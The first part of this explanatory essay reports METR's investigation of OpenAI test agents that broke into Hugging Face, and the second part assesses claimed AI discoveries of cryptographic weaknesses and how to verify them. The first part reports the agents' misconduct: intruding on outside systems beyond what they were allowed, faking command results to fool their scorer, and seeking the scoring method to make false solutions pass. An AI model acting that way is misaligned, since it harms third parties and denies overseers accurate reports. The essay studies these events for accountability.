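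The investigators used the board to check whether OpenAI had shown them everything. OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found 15 about attacking Hugging Face, but could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied the transcripts of all agents that matched a simple search for use of the board.

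With the larger set, the investigators linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. If the set had covered only 90 percent of messages, a result at least that good would occur in about one in 3,000 such samples. However, the check can't detect messages missing from the copy of the board, which also came from OpenAI.

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked command results. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the program they expected to score their work, not human investigators. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

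Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR didn't catch them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

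### What the investigators could not see or say

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed terms excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The Decoder reports that METR considers running the models and searching the training data necessary for a thorough investigation.

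OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators had collected more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them quote only 30, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also noted where OpenAI had removed details about how it trained the main model and how often the agents' environments had reset. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

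METR also disclosed that it had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. It depends on good relations with developers, and it admits that it made some decisions about the text partly for fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers have good reason to trust the report's counts more than its tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

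### Disputed details

OpenAI announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said the company did not know what had happened until Hugging Face's post. According to the August report, which largely settles the disagreement, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff found the link to its models themselves, but only after the post and a week after the attack had ended.

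The same report describes missed chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June an alert led staff to an earlier message board, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. Staff shut it down, made repairs, and resumed the tests two days later. The outside investigators did not check this part of the account, but OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

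OpenAI and METR also disagreed about the agents' motive. In July OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to make a false solution pass. Of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scoring and about 30 answers or other agents' work. An AI system classified the agents, and METR says the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore incomplete rather than plainly false.

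METR thought that one of OpenAI's public safeguards, a filter for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside METR's remit.

Hardly anyone disputed that the break-in had happened or that OpenAI's models had done it, which left the question of fault. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The alerts of June and July are very important to the question of fault, and the public knows about them because OpenAI disclosed them. The suit may make other developers less candid, but a court can order a company to hand over records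 that it would never show to investigators it had invited.

### Offers and conditions

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar offer. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a coalition of testing organizations that includes METR. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signers.

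The letter said evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, access and terms of work. It also said that no AI developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find, and that each developer should give several organizations access and let them say where they disagree. The letter asked for access to company boards and protection from retaliation. METR's own August report would arguably have failed the condition on editorial control.

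Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The letter's conditions would also require Accenture to have no other significant business with Anthropic.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, and discussed having staff watch the evaluators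 at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The fear is reasonable, but details of how a developer trained a model can be both trade secrets and important evidence about the model's risks.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say when the cuts were large. Reuters' sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract stating that developers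 already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Even a government can lose access that a developer grants voluntarily. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Some in Britain feared that only the US government would be able to review the most advanced models. Within days, Anthropic was offering other evaluators a place inside the company.

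### Who evaluates the evaluators

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. The head of one member organization, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent employment at a developer and pending job offers. The rules also can't stop a developer from rewarding a favourable report with future access.

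Such ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR did contradict OpenAI about the motive. But METR's admission about its drafting decisions supports the point about future access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of testing as well as the evaluators' independence, and better contracts would not resolve these doubts.

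### Which terms matter most

A developer's power to block reports weakens clean reports the most as evidence. Suppose an evaluator reports danger for 80 percent of dangerous models and, wrongly, for 5 percent of safe ones. A clean report is then 95/20, or 4.75, times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the developer can block reports and hire up to five evaluators in turn until one clears the model, and the evaluators' errors are independent, a safe model will almost certainly get a clean report, but a dangerous one will get one 67 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5.

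Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators works as a veto unless the evaluators can at least announce that Anthropic refused. Publicly listing every evaluation before it starts would let readers notice missing reports. Vetoes harm the credibility of alarming reports much less than that of reassuring ones, because an alarming report that a developer allows to appear resembles an admission.

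Access to raw logs matters about as much as freedom to publish. Even if METR had been free to publish everything after its second visit, it would have missed most of the activity, and it learned of the faked command results only on its third visit. Evaluators therefore need permission to read the logs and a way to test whether they are complete. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make such access produce useful results. One answer, proposed in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is for evaluators to try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

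Redaction is much less harmful if the evaluator can say what kind of material the developer removed and whether it affected the conclusions. Without that notice, a few cuts can reverse a report's meaning. Readers who get the notice still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about the missing parts, so a regulator or another evaluator should be able to see the full text.

Payment probably matters least if the fee is fixed in advance. METR took no fee from OpenAI, only about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but it still had reason to stay on good terms with the company. Pooled funding would remove the fee, but evaluators would still hope to be invited back. To remove both incentives, a regulator would have to choose the evaluators and be able to compel developers to admit them.

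## Secret AI discoveries in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They would not name the algorithms or describe the methods, whereas METR's investigators, who saw only part of OpenAI's records, could publish counts and quotations from them. Anthropic had already announced AI discoveries in cryptography twice that year, and both times it gave outsiders much more to examine.

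| Date | Discovery | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a common cipher | Two papers |
| 30 November | A quantum attack on the newest encryption standards, and three results that support them | Four papers with machine-checked proofs |
| 5 December | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The announcement |

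### The July attacks

The July results came from Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most common method of encrypting data. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full version has. The improved attack does not break the full version that people use.

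Within a day, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the HAWK attack roughly halves the scheme's *bits of security*. A system has 128 bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^128 steps. Halving 128 bits leaves 64, or about 2^64 steps, which a well-funded attacker can manage. HAWK's designers could compensate by doubling the key size, but that would make the scheme less efficient, and efficiency was the main argument for it. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, and the attack did not apply to Falcon, a related scheme much closer to adoption.

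Green was more troubled that the attack needed no new mathematics. It combined well-known tools in a new way, so other schemes may have similar weaknesses that an AI system could find by searching long enough. Green could make these judgments because he had access to the paper.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

The November papers concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American *post-quantum* standards meant to withstand quantum computers. A practical attack would have been serious. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic.

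Anthropic published the proofs in Lean as well as in ordinary prose. A Lean proof consists of a formal statement of the theorem followed by the steps, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Anyone can run the check without having to trust the sender. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce but no less believable, because the program rejects a false proof no matter how little effort went into writing it.

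The check does not show that the formal statement means the same as the paper's claim. Suppose a paper says an attack works on every key, but the formal statement covers only keys with some unusual property. Lean would accept the proof, and the paper would still mislead readers. According to Martin, Anthropic said that only AI models had compared its formal statements with its papers. The forged proof about Google's withheld circuit relied on a similar gap, since the program behind it checked less than readers assumed.

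Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem matters in practice. Theorems about speed usually describe how the work grows as keys get longer. An algorithm that takes *n*^100 steps counts as fast in theory, but for *n* = 256 it needs 2^800 steps, which no computer could finish. The check doesn't show who found the proof either, so readers have only Anthropic's word that it was Claude.

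Anthropic asked the Cryptography Incident Review Group to judge the results' practical significance before publication. Twenty-one cryptographers had launched the group on 29 November to advise on how to disclose breaks in encryption. The group found no new way for ordinary computers to attack lattice cryptography. The quantum attack would need far more than 2^1,000 operations even against the weakest version of the standards. The group expected other researchers to improve the attack, but could not say whether the improvements would ever be enough to break the standards.

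### Two months of rumours

By then, people had been hearing for weeks that AI had broken something more important. On 7 October, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, told cryptocurrency owners to prepare for the possibility that AI would break the mathematics protecting their wallets, "in the worst case in months not years". *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, who saw "no evidence whatsoever". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, advised people not to rush to move their funds.

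Anonymous posts in November claimed that AI had broken RSA, which protects much of online banking. The rumours gained weight when Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist, wrote about the subject on 25 November. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a page that tracked the evidence, quotes him as "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies were withholding at least one major discovery in cryptography. He had not seen the work and was much less confident about what it was. Two days later he wrote that he had specific information about one coming breakthrough, which was theoretical and would not endanger any system in use. He had no specific information about anything more dangerous.

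Aaronson separated what he knew from what he had heard, and the lattice papers confirmed his prediction within three days. His readers still had the CIA's problem with the Niger reports, because several reliable people may all have heard the same story from one employee. Others repeated the rumour without his distinctions. By 30 November Elon Musk had said he'd heard it from several people, and some investors gave it as a reason for selling bitcoin, according to Huxiu's *马斯克警告AI破解密码学，比特币要归零了？* (2026). Nobody had yet published a paper or shown a working attack.

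A stronger hint came the same day. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI would have reason to give that order whether it had already found a breakthrough or only feared finding one.

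America 2.0 rated the evidence about RSA "low" and listed in advance what would change that rating. The list included a published method checked by outside cryptographers, a repeatable demonstration on a full-size key, a statement by an AI company and an official warning. This was a sensible way to treat a claim that turned out to be false, but the approach gave no early warning of the weaknesses that did exist, partly because the page focused on RSA.

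People with inside knowledge added to the confusion. On 2 December Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). He later retreated to telling people to follow the government's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). The Financial Times then reported that the discovery did not affect RSA, according to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026).

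Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on 1 December and was at about $43,300 just before the two companies' announcement on 5 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the price rose to almost $44,700 within three minutes and was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon. Such prices reflect traders' fears, and they also show how much someone could earn from a false rumour. Starting a rumour costs nothing, and someone who had bet $1 million against bitcoin on 1 December would have been about $275,000 ahead by that afternoon.

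### What the governments confirmed

The first official confirmation came on 2 December, in two differing accounts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that discoveries by AI companies, together with the prospect of quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no "immediate and widespread threat", and Reuters could not reconcile the two accounts.

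In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, thinks the two texts differ because the first was for specialists and the second for the public. If an attack is so expensive that only a few organizations can afford it, the threat may be immediate without being widespread. That is plausible, since a foreign intelligence service might spend a fortune to read one military secret but not to learn a shopper's card number.

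The agencies reached the milder judgement, that the weakness is not urgent, "in consultation with these technology companies", which have an interest in keeping customers calm. The claim that a weakness exists is therefore better supported than the claim that it is not urgent. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, also called the NSA's warning "quite rare".

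On 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed the research that Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this statement seems to refer only to the lattice papers, although it is easy to mistake for confirmation of the private findings.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more direct. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that there had been a discovery and it was new and valid. This is the clearest confirmation so far from a body that doesn't sell AI. But the centre had learned of the discovery from the NSA. Its confirmation adds a great deal if the NSA shared the mathematics, because British experts could then check it themselves, but if the NSA shared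 only a summary, Whitehouse was repeating an American conclusion.

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and nobody had published any. But Soghoian's understanding is that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access if they spoke. If so, experts' silence doesn't show that they doubt the claim.

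### How independent the confirmations are

Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so each has reason to expose the other's mistakes. If both had found the same weakness without any contact, a shared error would be very unlikely. But in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say only that they "separately found weaknesses", which may not be the same ones. They also withhold the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether one company started looking after hearing that the other had succeeded. The public knows about the separate discoveries only from this statement, which the companies wrote together after consulting the US government about what to disclose.

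Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, the NSA and the British centre each make a statement that is five times as likely if the weakness is real as if it is not. If the four statements are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 5^4, or 625, and a reader who initially gave the weakness a 10 percent chance of being real should raise that to 99 percent. If the two government bodies only repeated what the companies told them, the ratio is 5^2, or 25, and the reader should raise it to 74 percent.

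The agencies probably did more than that. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and it is unlikely to have told military networks to hurry without checking the claim first. Mathematics is also easier to check than most intelligence, because the checker doesn't have to trust an informant. Wang suspects that the NSA has known about a weakness in elliptic curves since 2015, when it stopped approving the smaller ones. If so, its confirmation would be fully independent, but this is speculation, and Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence against Wang's theory.

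Anthropic's earlier disclosures also make claims of a secret discovery more credible, because after the HAWK attack it was no longer surprising that a model could find a serious weakness in a respected scheme. But the disclosures are a selected sample, since the companies published attacks that threatened nobody and withheld the ones that might. Valsorda wrote on 2 December that the lattice attack should, if anything, increase confidence in the new standards because it was the best the AI companies had found, but outsiders knew then only that it was the best the companies had published.

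### Acting early

Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, after previously planning to take several years. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031. A company that had fabricated the weakness would be paying for a lot of hurried engineering, so the faster schedule is a costly signal, but a moderate one. Both companies would have had to switch eventually, so the only added cost is that of switching sooner, and a reputation for security helps them sell their products.

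The companies have also so far only promised to change their encryption. Outsiders will be able to check part of that promise, because anyone who connects to a public server can see which encryption methods it offers, but they can't inspect the companies' internal systems. A false announcement could also be expensive for Anthropic, whose shares went on sale to the public on 19 November, because investors who lost money as a result could sue.

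Google's response created work for many other businesses. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 its browser would stop trusting any authority that uses a key on P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, to vouch for websites. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) calculates that about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on such a key. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most of the work falls on the authorities, which had about 100 days' notice.

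Google's plan also pointed to what the companies had declined to name. Valsorda had already inferred that 256-bit curves were at risk, because the NSA told operators to look for any elliptic curve other than two larger ones. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 a decade earlier, so its absence from the approved list was weak evidence of a new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency normally approves only one algorithm of each type. Chrome's decision is better evidence, because Chrome had trusted P-256 until then. The security writer Bruce Schneier also heard from an unnamed source that P-256 was "broken", which cryptographers call anything weaker than they had believed.

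Google was one of eight companies that publicly backed the government's call on 2 December. Its decision suggests that a well-informed company took the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that Google found the weakness independently, because somebody may have briefed the company.

### Breaking a key that someone else chose

The companies could give much stronger evidence without publishing their method. In a *challenge and response*, an outsider chooses a fresh test key, the claimant breaks it, and everyone checks the answer.

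ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* derives ten new public points every midnight directly from a public source of random numbers, so nobody, including the people who run the site, knows the matching secret numbers. If the challenger instead made a key in the usual way, by choosing the secret number first, sceptics could suspect that somebody had leaked it. Whoever finds one of the secret numbers can publish it, and any computer can confirm in a fraction of a second that it gives the right point.

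Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, discusses a rumour that the new method cuts the security of an *N*-bit curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3 bits. A 256-bit curve would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Cook estimates that breaking a single key would cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion under different assumptions. Testing the method on a smaller key would cost much less. For both methods, the table assumes 10,000 processor cores that each complete ten million steps a second.

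| Key size | Best public method | Rumoured method |
|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | 8 days | 2 seconds |
| 160 bits | 380,000 years | 1.3 days |
| 192 bits | 25 billion years | 6 years |
| 256 bits | 10^20 years | 15 million years |

A 112-bit key would prove little, because a patient claimant could break it with known methods. A correct answer to a fresh 160-bit challenge within a week would be close to conclusive evidence of a much faster method, because known methods would be too slow and good writing, forged logs or official endorsement could not produce the answer.

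Breaking a reduced-size key would not prove that an AI model had found the method, since a company could employ clever mathematicians. To show that the model had found it, an outside evaluator would have to give the model the key to break and watch it work. Breaking one such key also would not prove that the method scales up to full-size keys, although breaking keys of several sizes would show the trend.

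A failure to answer would be much weaker evidence. int08h asks what the attack needs besides the public key. It might need many signatures from the same device, or a huge table computed in advance for one curve. A company with a real discovery of either kind could fail a test that offered only a public key on another curve.

The answer is a number that reveals nothing about how the claimant found it, but taking part would confirm that elliptic curves are the weak point. The response times could also show how strong the attack is, because each extra 20 bits would multiply the time by about 100 with the rumoured method, compared with about 1,000 with the best public one. A claimant could hide the response times by releasing all the answers together on a date fixed in advance. Others would still learn that a solution exists, which is what drew so many people to Google's secret circuit.

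Challenges like this had already worked twice in 2026. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version of their scheme for others to attack, and the code from Anthropic's July research broke it within hours. In October an Anthropic team solved a puzzle that Valsorda had set three years earlier, about the origin of the arbitrary-looking numbers behind P-256 and related curves. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the numbers came from an ordinary random-number generator started with the clock time in 1997–98. He confirmed the answer by recomputing them with his own program. In both cases Anthropic also published its method, so nobody had to rely on the challenge alone.

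An engineer using the name EV_Trapper proposed a $250 million challenge to Cloudflare and seven other technology companies, partly to see whether AI could recover a Bitcoin private key. EconoTimes' *EV_Trapper Proposes $250 Million Bitcoin Cryptography Challenge* (2026) mentions no company that accepted. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit curve, so if Cook's estimate is right, a company could have a genuine method and still find the test too expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a test key of any size in their statement. If the rumour of a withheld discovery is accurate, recovering a 160-bit key would cost them very little.

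### Publishing or keeping quiet

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Google's circuit, which was useless without a large quantum computer. Valsorda infers that the new attack runs on ordinary computers, in which case a well-funded government could use it as soon as it learned the method. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and changing the encryption protects only messages sent afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

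They also argue that others besides American companies do such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The Rupture Brief notes that they use this argument to defend findings that outsiders cannot see. By the same reasoning, silence only delays adversaries, and defenders have to use the delay without knowing which systems to repair first. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade, as large as the one before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing, could itself take important systems offline. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say when a government considers keeping such a weakness secret.

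Naming the weak algorithm reveals much less than publishing the attack. By 4 December a specialist could guess from the NSA's advice and Google's deadline that P-256 was affected, so a capable attacker could work out where to look. A hospital's computer manager, however, might not know whether the warning applied to the hospital. Withholding the name at that stage probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Withholding the method until the most important systems have switched is easier to justify.

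The companies could also have used the review group again, letting its members study the attack in confidence and publish only which systems are at risk and roughly how much an attack costs. The joint statement mentions no outside reviewer except the US government. Even without an outside reviewer, the companies could publish a commitment to their written proof, so readers could later check that the companies had the proof in December 2026.
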